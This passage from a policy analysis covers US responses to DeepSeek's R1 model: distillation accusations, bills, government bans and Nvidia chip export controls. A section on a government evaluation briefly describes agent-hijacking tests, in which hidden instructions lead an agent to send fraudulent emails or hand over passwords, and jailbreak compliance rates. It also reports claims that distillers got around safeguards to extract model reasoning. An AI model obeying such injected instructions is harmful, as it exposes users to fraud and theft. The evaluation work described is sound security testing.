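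None of the three laboratories had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, responded to the later claim against Alibaba. He said that distillation was common across the industry and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). China's commerce ministry called the September allegations groundless and accused the US of a double standard, since American companies also use distillation. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on the allegations (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Both articles appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with its own interest in the dispute.

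The ministry is right that distillation itself is normal. Anthropic says so too, but it objects to the use of false accounts to get around its terms of service and its ban on Chinese customers. OpenAI is in a more awkward position. In the copyright part of his submission, Lehane defended training on other people's work on the grounds that models "extract patterns, linguistic structures, and contextual insights" from it, which would also be a fair description of distillation.

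American officials gradually became more certain than the public evidence justified. ASIS International describes an April 2026 memo in which Kratsios adopted the companies' complaint as a White House position. That month, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, stated as fact in written testimony to the House Select Committee that DeepSeek had used a distillation attack to create R1. OpenAI had first said only that DeepSeek "may have" done so. Mahmood cited DeepSeek's own description of using external data, but such data need not come from another company's model.

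In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 (Chow 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Some researchers objected that there was no evidence for the claim (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). In September, OpenAI made its own distillation accusation (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

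Anthropic's later figures are much larger. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. DeepSeek's daily average, about 860,000, was nearly six times the total Anthropic had reported for it in February. These figures count exchanges with Claude and don't measure how much the Chinese models improved as a result.

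Anthropic used the accusations to support chip controls, which it already favoured. It argued that distillation makes Chinese laboratories look more innovative than they are, so people wrongly conclude that the controls don't work. It added that copying at scale still requires advanced chips, so limiting chips also limits distillation. This is plausible, but distillation also weakens the controls, because a laboratory that can learn from Claude's answers needs less computing power of its own.

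Anthropic also said no company could solve the problem alone. By October it was reporting that new safeguards had cut the data available to distillers by 90% to 99%, so a company can apparently do a lot without new government restrictions.

### What the companies wanted before R1

| Company | Commercial interest | Security argument | Position before R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tighter controls slow its Chinese rivals and cost it no customers in China | China could gain a military advantage from powerful AI | Argued for stronger chip controls weeks earlier |
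| OpenAI | Limits on a much cheaper rival, plus help with copyright, state laws and data centres | China could use DeepSeek to collect data or cause harm | Had most of its agenda already, but probably not the limits on Chinese models |
| Nvidia | Access to a market it valued at $50 billion | The US is stronger if China depends on American chips | Huang was making the argument by May 2023 |

Anthropic and Nvidia wanted opposite policies, but both presented DeepSeek's success as support for what they already wanted. R1 seems to have given them a new argument without changing their aims. OpenAI's request for limits on Chinese models and its complaint about distillation are more likely to reflect new aims, though the suspected distillation that Microsoft reportedly noticed had begun before R1.

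Analysts with no chips or models to sell were divided in much the same way as the companies, so commercial interest can't be the only reason for the disagreement. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) agreed with Amodei that R1 showed the need for better controls and that the government should restrict the H20. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) was closer to Nvidia's view and argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress.

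The split also makes it harder to tell whether lobbying worked. Anthropic had asked officials to tighten the chip rules and Nvidia had asked for looser ones, so a change in either direction would match one company's request.

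## The first response of the White House and Congress

The earliest known reaction to R1 inside the US government came from the Navy, three days before Nvidia's shares fell. On the morning of Friday 24 January 2025, an email about "a new AI model called DeepSeek" went to a Navy headquarters mailing list. It told recipients not to download, install or use the model "in any capacity", at work or at home, because of "potential security and ethical concerns" about its origin and use. Newsio's *U.S. Navy bans use of DeepSeek due to ‘security and ethical concerns’* (2025), a repost of CNBC's report, traces the warning to an advisory from a cyber-security manager at a naval aviation centre.

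The Navy confirmed that the email was real but, according to Stars and Stripes (2025), said people had misread internal correspondence as a specific ban on DeepSeek. A spokesperson pointed to an earlier policy on generative AI in general. The word "ban", which GZERO Media and many others used, is therefore probably too strong. The sender seems to have applied an existing rule to a product that sailors had suddenly started hearing about.

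The warning email went out that Friday, before the stock market crash and before DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT in the App Store. So at least one security response began before the market reacted. It was a small response, because a warning email takes little effort to send, and there is no sign that anyone in the White House knew about it.

### What the White House said

The known statements about DeepSeek from the president and his advisers all date from the day of the fall or later.

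| Date in 2025 | Who | Action or statement | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 January | Navy staff | Warn colleagues not to use DeepSeek | Before the fall |
| 27 January | David Sacks | Posts that the AI race "will be very competitive" | Day of the fall |
| 27 January, 5:33 p.m. | Trump | Calls R1 a wake-up call and a positive development | After trading closed |
| 27 January | Mike Johnson, Speaker of the House | Criticises China over AI | Day of the fall |
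| 28 January | White House officials | Evaluate DeepSeek's effect on national security, according to Reuters | After the fall |

Trump discussed DeepSeek in a speech to House Republicans at his golf resort near Miami. The official transcript on the US government's govinfo site is 20 pages long, mostly about immigration, taxes and tariffs, with less than one page on DeepSeek. News reports usually quoted his phrase "wake-up call", which makes him sound more alarmed than he was.

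Trump began his remarks with his order of the previous week, which revoked Biden's AI rules. He then said he had been reading "over the last couple of days" about a Chinese company with a faster and much cheaper way of making AI. He thought this was good "because you don't have to spend as much money", and he expected American companies to copy the method, spend less and "get the same result, hopefully". But he cautioned that "nobody really knows" whether the reports were true. He then called R1 a wake-up call for "our industries", which needed to be "laser-focused on competing to win", and ended by again describing it as a positive development.

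Trump's reasons were commercial. In that passage he proposed that American companies compete harder with less regulation, and he did not mention spying, users' data, the Chinese military or chip controls. His remark about the last couple of days suggests he heard of DeepSeek over the weekend, when press coverage surged, though he may have been speaking loosely.

Trump also threatened tariffs on foreign chips in the same speech, which the transcript helps to date. Trading had ended about an hour and a half earlier, so the threat can't have contributed to Monday's fall, though it could have affected prices from Tuesday onwards.

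Sacks also wrote about competition, saying he was "confident in the U.S. but we can't be complacent", and argued that R1 showed Trump was right to revoke Biden's order. Like the companies that had lobbied Washington, he used R1 to support a decision he already favoured.

Mike Johnson took a harder line towards China than Trump did (Axios, *Johnson bashes China on AI, Trump calls DeepSeek development "positive"*, 2025). The next day, Trump's press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, told reporters that the National Security Council was looking into what R1 meant for national security, and repeated the president's line about a wake-up call. Within about a day, the White House was treating R1 both as a lesson for business and as a possible threat. The review is good evidence that national-security concerns had reached the president's staff, but it came after the market fall, and the White House did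 not announce any findings.

By February the security language had become more prominent. At a summit in Paris on 11 February, Vice President JD Vance warned other governments about cheap technology that authoritarian states subsidise and export, citing surveillance cameras and 5G equipment. Many listeners thought he was also referring to DeepSeek.

### The AI Action Plan

Trump had already ordered an AI action plan on 23 January, so R1 did not cause the White House to write one. Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser, published the plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025, a day after the deadline. Most of its more than 90 recommendations concern things that officials or companies had wanted before R1, such as lighter regulation, quicker permits for data centres and more electricity.

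The plan does not name DeepSeek. If R1 influenced the plan, it most likely did so in the recommendations on open-weight models and on Chinese models.

America's AI Action Plan argued that open-weight models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research, and it called on the government to encourage American developers to release them. Zuckerberg had made nearly the same argument to Meta's investors two days after the share-price fall, and OpenAI had written to the White House about "democratic" AI in March. But federal support for open weights predated R1. In July 2024 a Commerce Department agency under Biden had advised against restricting them and recommended that the government watch for risks instead. R1 may have helped to turn tolerance of open models into active promotion, but the evidence is slight, since the administration already disliked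 regulation and several American companies stood to gain.

The recommendation on Chinese models is easier to connect to DeepSeek. The plan directed the Commerce Department to test advanced models from China for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points. It also called for checking foreign AI for backdoors. These are security measures, but officials probably wouldn't have asked for them if Americans weren't using Chinese models. DeepSeek had made that use a concern in January, and it was the first company whose models the department tested under the plan.

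The document did not recommend banning Chinese models from the American market or adopt OpenAI's suggestion that trusted countries might prohibit them in data centres.

### The government's tests of DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models, published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025. It compared the original R1, its May update and the newer DeepSeek V3.1 with four American models (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks.

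| What CAISI measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and cyber tasks | The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance |
| Hijacking of AI agents | Agents built on the updated R1 were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions |
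| Jailbreaks | The updated R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models |
| Chinese state narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading ones |

In a hijacking test, evaluators give an agent an ordinary job, such as sorting emails, and hide an attacker's instructions in the material it reads. A hijacked agent might send fraudulent emails or hand over somebody's password. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusal to help with something harmful.

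The security results are the most useful part of CAISI's evaluation for anyone deciding whether to run DeepSeek's models, and they support the early worries about R1's weak safeguards. But CAISI tested the weights on its own servers, so the results don't apply to every product built on them. Microsoft, for example, had added its own content filters to R1. Tests on downloaded weights also can't show what DeepSeek does with data from its app, which was the main concern officials had cited for banning the app.

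During the January panic, R1 was about 27 times cheaper than o1-preview per output token. CAISI's later finding that an American model was cheaper does not necessarily contradict this, because that model was GPT-5 mini, a small model that OpenAI released in August 2025. R1 could have become poor value by September even if it was a bargain in January. CAISI also compared the cost of reaching a given level of performance, which depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens used, so a model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it writes very long answers.

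Cryptopolitan's *The US government labels DeepSeek a national security risk* (2025) reports that CAISI found Chinese models behind on performance, cost, security and adoption. GovConExec adds that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January. Adoption could grow that quickly and still be behind if it started from a small base.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick responded to the evaluation by calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". His department promotes American business as well as running export controls, and the evaluation served both purposes. It compared prices, which a government tester worried only about security would have had little reason to do. The measurements may still be accurate, but readers should check which American model CAISI used for each comparison. GovConExec notes that the government's purchasing agency was adding Claude,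 Gemini and ChatGPT to its list of approved products, so American companies were gaining government business while DeepSeek was losing it.

### Bills in Congress

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the broadest bill on 29 January 2025, nine days after R1's release. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would ban imports of AI technology from China, exports of it to China, joint research with many Chinese institutions and American investment in Chinese AI. The bill uses the penalties in export-control law, which allows up to 20 years in prison for deliberate violations.

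Commentators noticed that Hawley's bill could make it a crime to download R1. It would also have stopped Microsoft and Amazon from adding new DeepSeek models to their catalogues. R1 very likely prompted the bill, given its timing and Hawley's references to DeepSeek. His stated reason was national power. The bill went to committee, and most bills go no further.

On 6 February, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, proposed a narrower measure. Their No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act would keep the app off federal employees' phones and computers. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Bill Seeks to Ban DeepSeek From Government Devices*, Gottheimer said the United States had evidence that the technology was designed to steal Americans' data. That claim went beyond the public evidence, which showed that DeepSeek stored users' data in China but not that it was designed to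 steal the data.

The Senate version, described in Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, would give the White House budget office 60 days to write standards requiring agencies to remove the app. Congress could move so fast because it had used almost the same wording against TikTok in December 2022. Legislators who saw another popular Chinese app collecting Americans' data could reuse most of the earlier law's text for DeepSeek.

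In June, John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, proposed a more general approach. Their No Adversarial AI Act would have the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of officials who assess risky suppliers, list AI systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Agencies would need an exemption, such as for research or counter-terrorism, to buy or use anything on the list. A company could get off the list by proving it did not belong there. The advantage over naming DeepSeek is that Congress would not have to pass a new law whenever a different Chinese company became popular.

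### The Select Committee's case against DeepSeek

Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had made the fullest official case against the company two months earlier, on 16 April 2025, in the committee's report *DeepSeek Unmasked*. They argued that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China, censors its answers to suit the Chinese Communist Party, probably copied American models, and relies on Nvidia chips that export controls were meant to keep from China. The evidence for these claims varies a lot in quality.

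The data claim is the best supported, because DeepSeek states in its own privacy policy that it keeps data in China. The committee also linked DeepSeek's systems to China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company that the US government associates with the Chinese military. Security researchers had found code on DeepSeek's login page that could connect to China Mobile. But the Associated Press reported in February that the researchers hadn't seen any data go there when they tested logins from North America, although they couldn't rule it out for other users.

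The committee said DeepSeek altered or suppressed 85% of answers on subjects such as democracy, Taiwan, Hong Kong and human rights. That is believable given how the app responds to questions about Tiananmen Square. But the figure covers only politically sensitive questions, so it is weak evidence of how the model handles ordinary work. Users can also get around the censorship because R1's weights are open. Perplexity, an American search company, had already published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer such questions.

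The committee relied heavily on OpenAI for the copying claim. The company told it that DeepSeek employees had got around safeguards to extract the reasoning of OpenAI's models. If true, this would answer the objection that DeepSeek couldn't have copied reasoning it couldn't see. But OpenAI was a competitor that had asked for government help the month before, and outsiders couldn't inspect its records. DeepSeek denied copying OpenAI's reasoning when referees asked later that year.

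The committee's estimate that DeepSeek had tens of thousands of chips came from industry analysts. Nvidia could legally sell many of these chips to China at the time, so the total does not measure smuggling. It fits better with the committee's criticism that the export rules had been too loose.

Much of the report therefore repeated other people's findings, compiled by legislators who had wanted tougher policy towards China before R1. But the committee also used powers that journalists and researchers lack. Along with the report, it sent Nvidia a letter demanding records of its sales in Asia and its dealings with DeepSeek.

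On 28 January 2026 Moolenaar described some of the results in a letter to Lutnick. According to Reuters, he wrote that Nvidia's staff had helped DeepSeek make large gains in training efficiency through "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". He also quoted an internal Nvidia document, according to which V3 had needed only 2.788 million hours on H800 chips.

These records are new evidence that the companies worked together, but the Nvidia employees quoted may only have been summarising DeepSeek's V3 report. That report, published in December 2024, contains the same figure and a very similar phrase about co-design. Outsiders would need to know what Nvidia's engineers did, and when, to judge how much the company contributed.

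Moolenaar conceded that Nvidia's help to DeepSeek dated from 2024, when there was no public sign that the Chinese military used DeepSeek's technology, and that Nvidia had treated the company as an ordinary customer. Selling the H800 to China had been legal until late 2023, and chipmakers routinely help large customers use their products well. Nvidia replied that China's military had plenty of domestic chips and would be foolish to depend on American ones. If Moolenaar is right about the help, Nvidia's engineers helped achieve the low training cost that later led investors to sell Nvidia's shares.

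### Which law restricted defence use

Congress first restricted DeepSeek by law in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, the annual defence policy act, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025. Accounts differ on what the act covers, mainly because two sections deal with DeepSeek.

The text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days, until 17 January 2026, to remove DeepSeek's AI from the Defense Department's systems and devices. Contractors may not use it in work for the department, though they can still use it for other customers. The ban also covers AI from High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, and from any company that High-Flyer owns, funds, supports or holds at least 20% of. The secretary can grant waivers for research, testing, intelligence work and critical missions.

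For other Chinese AI companies, the secretary only had to "consider issuing" guidance. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* blurs this difference by describing the section as a ban on systems from DeepSeek or from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The section automatically bans DeepSeek and High-Flyer, but a contractor could keep using an Alibaba model unless the secretary decided it was a risk and issued guidance against it.

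Section 6604 gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to write standards for removing the DeepSeek app from the intelligence agencies' national security systems, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*. The mechanism, the deadline and much of the wording match the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, proposed in February 2025, so part of that proposal became law ten months later. The original bill was broader, covering all executive agencies, and gave the job to the budget office instead of the intelligence director.

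| Measure | Date | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley's decoupling bill | January 2025 | AI trade, research and investment with China | Proposed |
| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act | February 2025 | The DeepSeek app on all federal devices | Proposed; a narrower version became section 6604 |
| No Adversarial AI Act | June 2025 | Listed AI from four countries, in federal agencies | Proposed |
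| Defence act, section 1532 | December 2025 | DeepSeek's and High-Flyer's AI in the Defense Department and its contracts | Law |
| Defence act, section 6604 | December 2025 | The DeepSeek app on intelligence agencies' national security systems | Law |

The act's date and section number are also easy to confuse. The act has "2026" in its title but dates from 2025, and the previous year's defence act also has a section 1532, on high-performance computing. Biden signed that earlier act in December 2024, before R1 existed. The news in March 2026 that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk added to the confusion. Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026) correctly pointed out that DeepSeek had no such label, but the deadline for removing DeepSeek from Pentagon systems, set by a different law, had passed six weeks earlier.

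The two sections also differ in how they treat open weights. Section 6604 covers the app and any successor "application or service", which fits the worry about data going to China. Section 1532 covers any AI that DeepSeek developed, including a copy of R1 running on an American server with no connection to the company. Concern about users' data can't justify that on its own, so legislators must also have distrusted the models or wanted to avoid depending on a Chinese supplier. Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security* describes the ban as part of a longer trend in which Congress has used defence acts to remove Chinese technology, most notably Huawei's telecoms equipment in the act for 2019.

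Section 1532 is strongly connected to R1 because it names DeepSeek. By December 2025 Alibaba and Moonshot were also releasing good open-weight models, so a Congress responding only to Chinese capability would have had little reason to single out DeepSeek, the best known of the three. The share-price fall may have contributed to that choice, since a one-day loss of nearly $600 billion in one company's market value made DeepSeek front-page news. In that case the fall affected which company the security measure targeted, but the reason for the measure came from an older policy towards Chinese technology.

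### Bans on government use

Government departments restricted DeepSeek without waiting for Congress. In a letter to the Pentagon's chief information officer, Senator Ted Budd (2025) cited a Bloomberg report of 30 January that Pentagon employees had used DeepSeek's chatbot for days before the department blocked it. Congressional administrators urged their own offices not to use it, a request that *Navy, Congress Ban DeepSeek as Security Concerns Grow* describes as a ban. The Commerce Department took DeepSeek off its employees' devices on 18 March, according to Global Trade Alert, a database of government measures that affect trade.

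State governments were just as quick. Texas acted first, followed by New York on 10 February and Virginia on 11 February. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) explains that Virginia's governor banned DeepSeek from state devices, equipment the state lends to contractors, and state wireless networks. Legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills that would also cover other Chinese AI models.

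North Dakota's information technology department, NDIT (2025), gave unusually specific reasons for blocking DeepSeek on 10 March. After a risk assessment, its staff objected to DeepSeek's collection of personal information, including the rhythm of users' typing, and its storage of that data in China. They also cited a January leak that had exposed over a million records, which is a good reason to distrust the company's security regardless of one's view of the Chinese government.

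Other countries took similar steps for somewhat different reasons. At the end of January, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data because it was dissatisfied with the company's answers about privacy. Taiwan told public bodies not to use DeepSeek, and Australia removed it from government devices on 4 February. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries also blocked it in February, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The title of the OECD's *Global Ban on AI Chatbot DeepSeek Over Security and Privacy Fears* (2025) overstates these measures, since most governments restricted only their own staff. The OECD's monitor classed the case as a hazard, meaning a potential harm, because it had no record of actual damage.

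Nearly all these measures came after Nvidia's fall, but that is poor evidence that the fall caused them. DeepSeek reached the top of the App Store that same weekend, and officials have little reason to block an app until their employees start using it. The app's sudden popularity could explain both the timing of the bans and some of the attention from investors. OpenAI's submission calling DeepSeek "state-controlled" came in March, after the Pentagon and several states and allies had acted, so its lobbying can't explain the early bans. These governments would probably have restricted the app even if Nvidia's shares had held steady, since they gave security or privacy reasons and the Navy had issued its warning before the crash.

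The broadest US restriction came much later, when the Department of Homeland Security ordered all federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the department published its notice in the Federal Register on 20 October 2026, a day after releasing it, but that the order is dated 24 July. Nagle's *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (2026) and EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026) also date the order to July.

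Chen (2026), in *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies*, wrote that the decision came a couple of days after DeepSeek released its latest model, which makes it look like a reaction to that release. An order from July can't have been a reaction to that release, and it is also hard to present as a quick response to R1, which was then 18 months old.

Homeland Security acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, on a recommendation from the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which would also draw up the list under the No Adversarial AI Act. Officials used a law about six years older than R1 to impose on one company the kind of restriction that Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi wanted to require for a whole class of companies.

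The order covers DeepSeek, its affiliates and "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". An American program that runs R1 on American servers would presumably fall under it. National security systems are exempt, and some come under the defence act instead. Agencies had 60 days to ask for an exception. Counting from 24 July, that period ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public learned of the order, though Bot Mutiny notes that the notice doesn't explain how to count the 60 days.

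In its reasons, the department called DeepSeek a "privately-owned company", which is more careful than OpenAI's "state-controlled". The danger it described is that DeepSeek has servers in China, where the law gives the authorities wide access to private companies' systems. An official who types a question into the app might reveal something useful about a government programme. The department also cited security research that had documented serious flaws in the iPhone app. It raised malware only as a possibility, writing that the models "may contain malware".

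The order's footnotes link it to Congress. In them, Homeland Security cited DeepSeek's privacy policy, an analysis by the security company NowSecure and a House select committee report, almost certainly *DeepSeek Unmasked*. Citing the House report is the kind of intermediate step that researchers look for in process tracing, because it connects legislators' alarm in April 2025 to a binding order the following year. Bot Mutiny's account of the order does not list share prices or American companies' sales among the department's reasons.

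China's foreign ministry responded that Washington was overstretching the concept of national security. The order still does not restrict most of DeepSeek's American users because, as The Korea Times points out, private businesses and individuals remain free to use its products. A bank, for example, can build on R1 even though its regulator is not allowed to.

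## Testing the two channels on chip export controls

Chip export controls are the clearest test of the two channels because commercial and security interests conflict over them. An agency that bans DeepSeek from its phones protects data and also helps American AI companies, so either motive could explain the ban. A new licence requirement reduces sales for Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, so officials who impose one are overruling the company. Lifting one means overruling colleagues who worry about the Chinese military. The conflict is not quite complete, because Anthropic gains from tighter rules.

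The direction of a decision shows which side won, but not whether R1 helped it win, because people on both sides cited R1 as proof.

### What R1 proved about the controls

The argument that R1 showed the controls to be a failure has three premises:

1. The controls aimed to keep China from training models close to the best American ones.
2. DeepSeek trained such a model while the controls were in force.
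3. A shortage of chips pushed DeepSeek to find more efficient methods, so the controls may even have helped it.

The first premise applies only to the most ambitious version of the policy. In the discussion with Sheehan, Winter-Levy accepted that R1 cast doubt on the hope of stopping China from training any highly capable model, but he thought a more realistic aim was to slow the spread of powerful AI through China's economy and military. R1 provides little evidence about whether the controls can do that, because training one good model takes far less computing power than serving billions of people.

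The second premise is chronologically correct, but the 2022 rules still let DeepSeek buy H800s. R1 is therefore good evidence that the first version of the controls was badly designed, but much weaker evidence about the later version.

Sheehan agreed with part of the third premise, as he thought DeepSeek's efficiency was probably a side effect of the controls. But a laboratory with plenty of chips can use efficient methods too, and DeepSeek had published many of its methods. Scarcity may explain why DeepSeek found them first, but it need not have left DeepSeek better off than it would have been with more chips.

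The opposite argument, that R1 showed why the controls matter, also has three premises:

1. DeepSeek trained its models mostly on chips it had bought before the rules tightened.
2. It was still short of computing power.
3. More computing power would have let it do more.

The first premise is well supported, but it only explains why the controls didn't stop R1, not whether the tighter version works. For the second, Winter-Levy pointed out that DeepSeek's chief executive had named access to computing power as the company's main obstacle. A founder might exaggerate a shortage to get government help, though admitting to one is also awkward for a company with customers to serve. The third premise is the least controversial, since more chips allow more experiments and let more people use the finished model. Winter-Levy expected the American lead to grow again as US companies installed newer chips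 that China couldn't buy, but nobody could check that prediction in January 2025.

The two arguments rely on nearly all the same facts. R1 could not settle the dispute because it is roughly what one would expect whether the controls were useless or useful but late.

Even people who thought the controls had failed disagreed about what to do. Senators Warren, a Democrat, and Hawley, a Republican, called DeepSeek "an export control failure", blamed the Commerce Department for giving in to corporate lobbying, and wanted tighter rules. Trump already wanted tariffs, and Howard Lutnick, his nominee for commerce secretary, told senators that controls without tariffs behind them were "like a whack-a-mole model", according to the Washington Examiner's *Takeaways from Lutnick confirmation hearing for commerce secretary*.

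### April 2025: a licence for the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 rules stopped it from selling the H800 there. It computes more slowly than Nvidia's best chips but has fast connections to memory and to other chips, so it is good at running a trained model.

Staff in the Biden administration had already recommended restricting it, but senior officials left office without acting, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Trump officials discuss tighter curbs on Nvidia’s China sales*. Trump had also ordered a general review of export controls on 20 January, the day of R1's release.

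R1 brought the H20 into that review. On 29 January the House Select Committee on China (2025) wrote to the national security adviser, Michael Waltz, asking him to consider controls on the chip. The committee claimed that DeepSeek's model had made "extensive use" of H20s, although DeepSeek had reported training V3 on H800s. At his hearing the same day, Lutnick said DeepSeek had found ways around the controls and promised a strong response. He said, "Stop using our tools to compete with us" (Bloomberg Law, *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek Isn’t ‘Above Board’*, 2025).

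R1 also increased demand for the H20. Nellis and Freifeld's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* reports that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance ordered more of the chips because their customers wanted to use DeepSeek's cheap models. Chinese companies bought $16 billion worth in the first three months of 2025, partly to stockpile them before any ban. Commercial demand for DeepSeek's models connected the two channels by giving security officials a stronger reason to worry about the chip that ran them.

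Nvidia's Jensen Huang attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club in early April. On 9 April, Feng and Allyn (2025) reported in *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* that the White House had shelved its plan to restrict exports of Nvidia's H20 chip. One of their sources said Nvidia had promised new investment in American data centres. But the government told Nvidia that same day that it would need a licence, so the reprieve lasted less than a week. On 14 April officials added that the requirement would last indefinitely, and Nvidia disclosed it to investors the next day.

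According to a filing by Nvidia (2025), the government said it was concerned that the chips might be "used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China". Nvidia's shares fell about 6% in after-hours trading. The company expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use, but eventually took a charge of $4.5 billion. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement, about a tenth of its revenue, and expected to lose another $8 billion of sales in the next quarter (Nvidia, 2025).

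Security officials got the outcome they wanted this time, at real cost to a company that had just offered the president investment. The main doubt is whether security was the reason. On 9 April Trump also raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125%, and Feng and Allyn's sources had expected the trade war to include the H20. The chip restriction could therefore have been meant as bargaining pressure.

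R1 probably helped turn a proposal that Biden's officials had set aside into a requirement. Legislators named DeepSeek in letters asking for the restriction, and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued on the day of Nvidia's announcement that the computer used to train V3 had likely broken existing rules on supercomputers. But neither the reason given to Nvidia nor the Commerce Department's public statement mentioned DeepSeek, so there is no direct evidence that the letters led to the decision.

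### May 2025: the end of the diffusion rule

On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply with Biden's diffusion rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests at the time from industry and from American allies, many of which faced limits on how many chips they could buy.

R1 is a poor explanation for this. Nvidia and Oracle had publicly opposed the rule before R1 came out. In February, a month after the shock, some Trump officials were discussing tighter worldwide limits, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2025). If R1 had driven the decision, it's hard to see why officials would have considered tightening the limits while the alarm was fresh, then abandoned them in May.

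Sales to the Persian Gulf fit the timing better. Trump was visiting the region that week, and Nvidia's results for the quarter list a partnership with the Saudi company Humain and a large data-centre project in Abu Dhabi. The diffusion rule would have limited chip exports to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Winter-Levy predicted in January that companies would use DeepSeek's success to argue for scrapping the rule. R1 may have given them that argument, but Nvidia and Oracle had objected to the rule without it.

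### Summer 2025: the H20 returns, for a fee

On 14 July Nvidia said the US government had assured it of licences to sell the H20 in China again. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from those sales, and said he had first asked for 20%.

A revenue share makes little sense as a security measure. If a chip would help China build a dangerous supercomputer, it would do so whether or not the US Treasury received a payment. A 15% share of the $8 billion in quarterly sales that Nvidia had expected to lose would have been $1.2 billion, so the government now had its own financial reason to allow the sales.

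One of two competing explanations for the reversal is Huang's lobbying. Finance Magnates' *How Jensen Huang Got Trump to Greenlight AI Chips for China*, relaying New York Times reporting, describes him working through political intermediaries and former Trump officials to argue that limited sales would help America. The other explanation is rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, electronics and weapons. China dominates their processing and had restricted exports in April in response to Trump's tariffs. Lutnick told Reuters in July that the H20's return was part of the trade deal over magnets.

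Comparing July with April suggests that the trade deal explains the July concession better than lobbying does, or at least that lobbying wasn't enough. Huang had access to Trump in April and lost the argument within days. He still had access in July, but by then the loss of Chinese magnets had begun to hurt American manufacturers and the two governments were negotiating. His lobbying may have mattered because it gave Trump a respectable argument for a concession he already had reasons to make.

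That argument was Huang's familiar one, that China should be kept dependent on American chips. Lutnick adopted it too, six months after telling senators that China should stop using American tools to compete. R1 can't account for his change of mind, because he had cited DeepSeek when promising tougher controls, although the new position would have appealed to anyone who believed R1 had shown the controls to be counterproductive.

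### December 2025 and January 2026: permission for the H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the money going to the US government. He said he had told President Xi Jinping. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* described the H200 as almost six times as powerful as the H20 and called such sales a substantial departure from the administration's own strategy. In January 2025 Winter-Levy had doubted that Trump would respond to a Chinese breakthrough by letting China buy more advanced American chips. Trump allowed such sales eleven months later, but not in response to the breakthrough.

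The permission became a rule on 15 January 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse such licences. It now promised to judge each application for sales to China on its merits, under several conditions:

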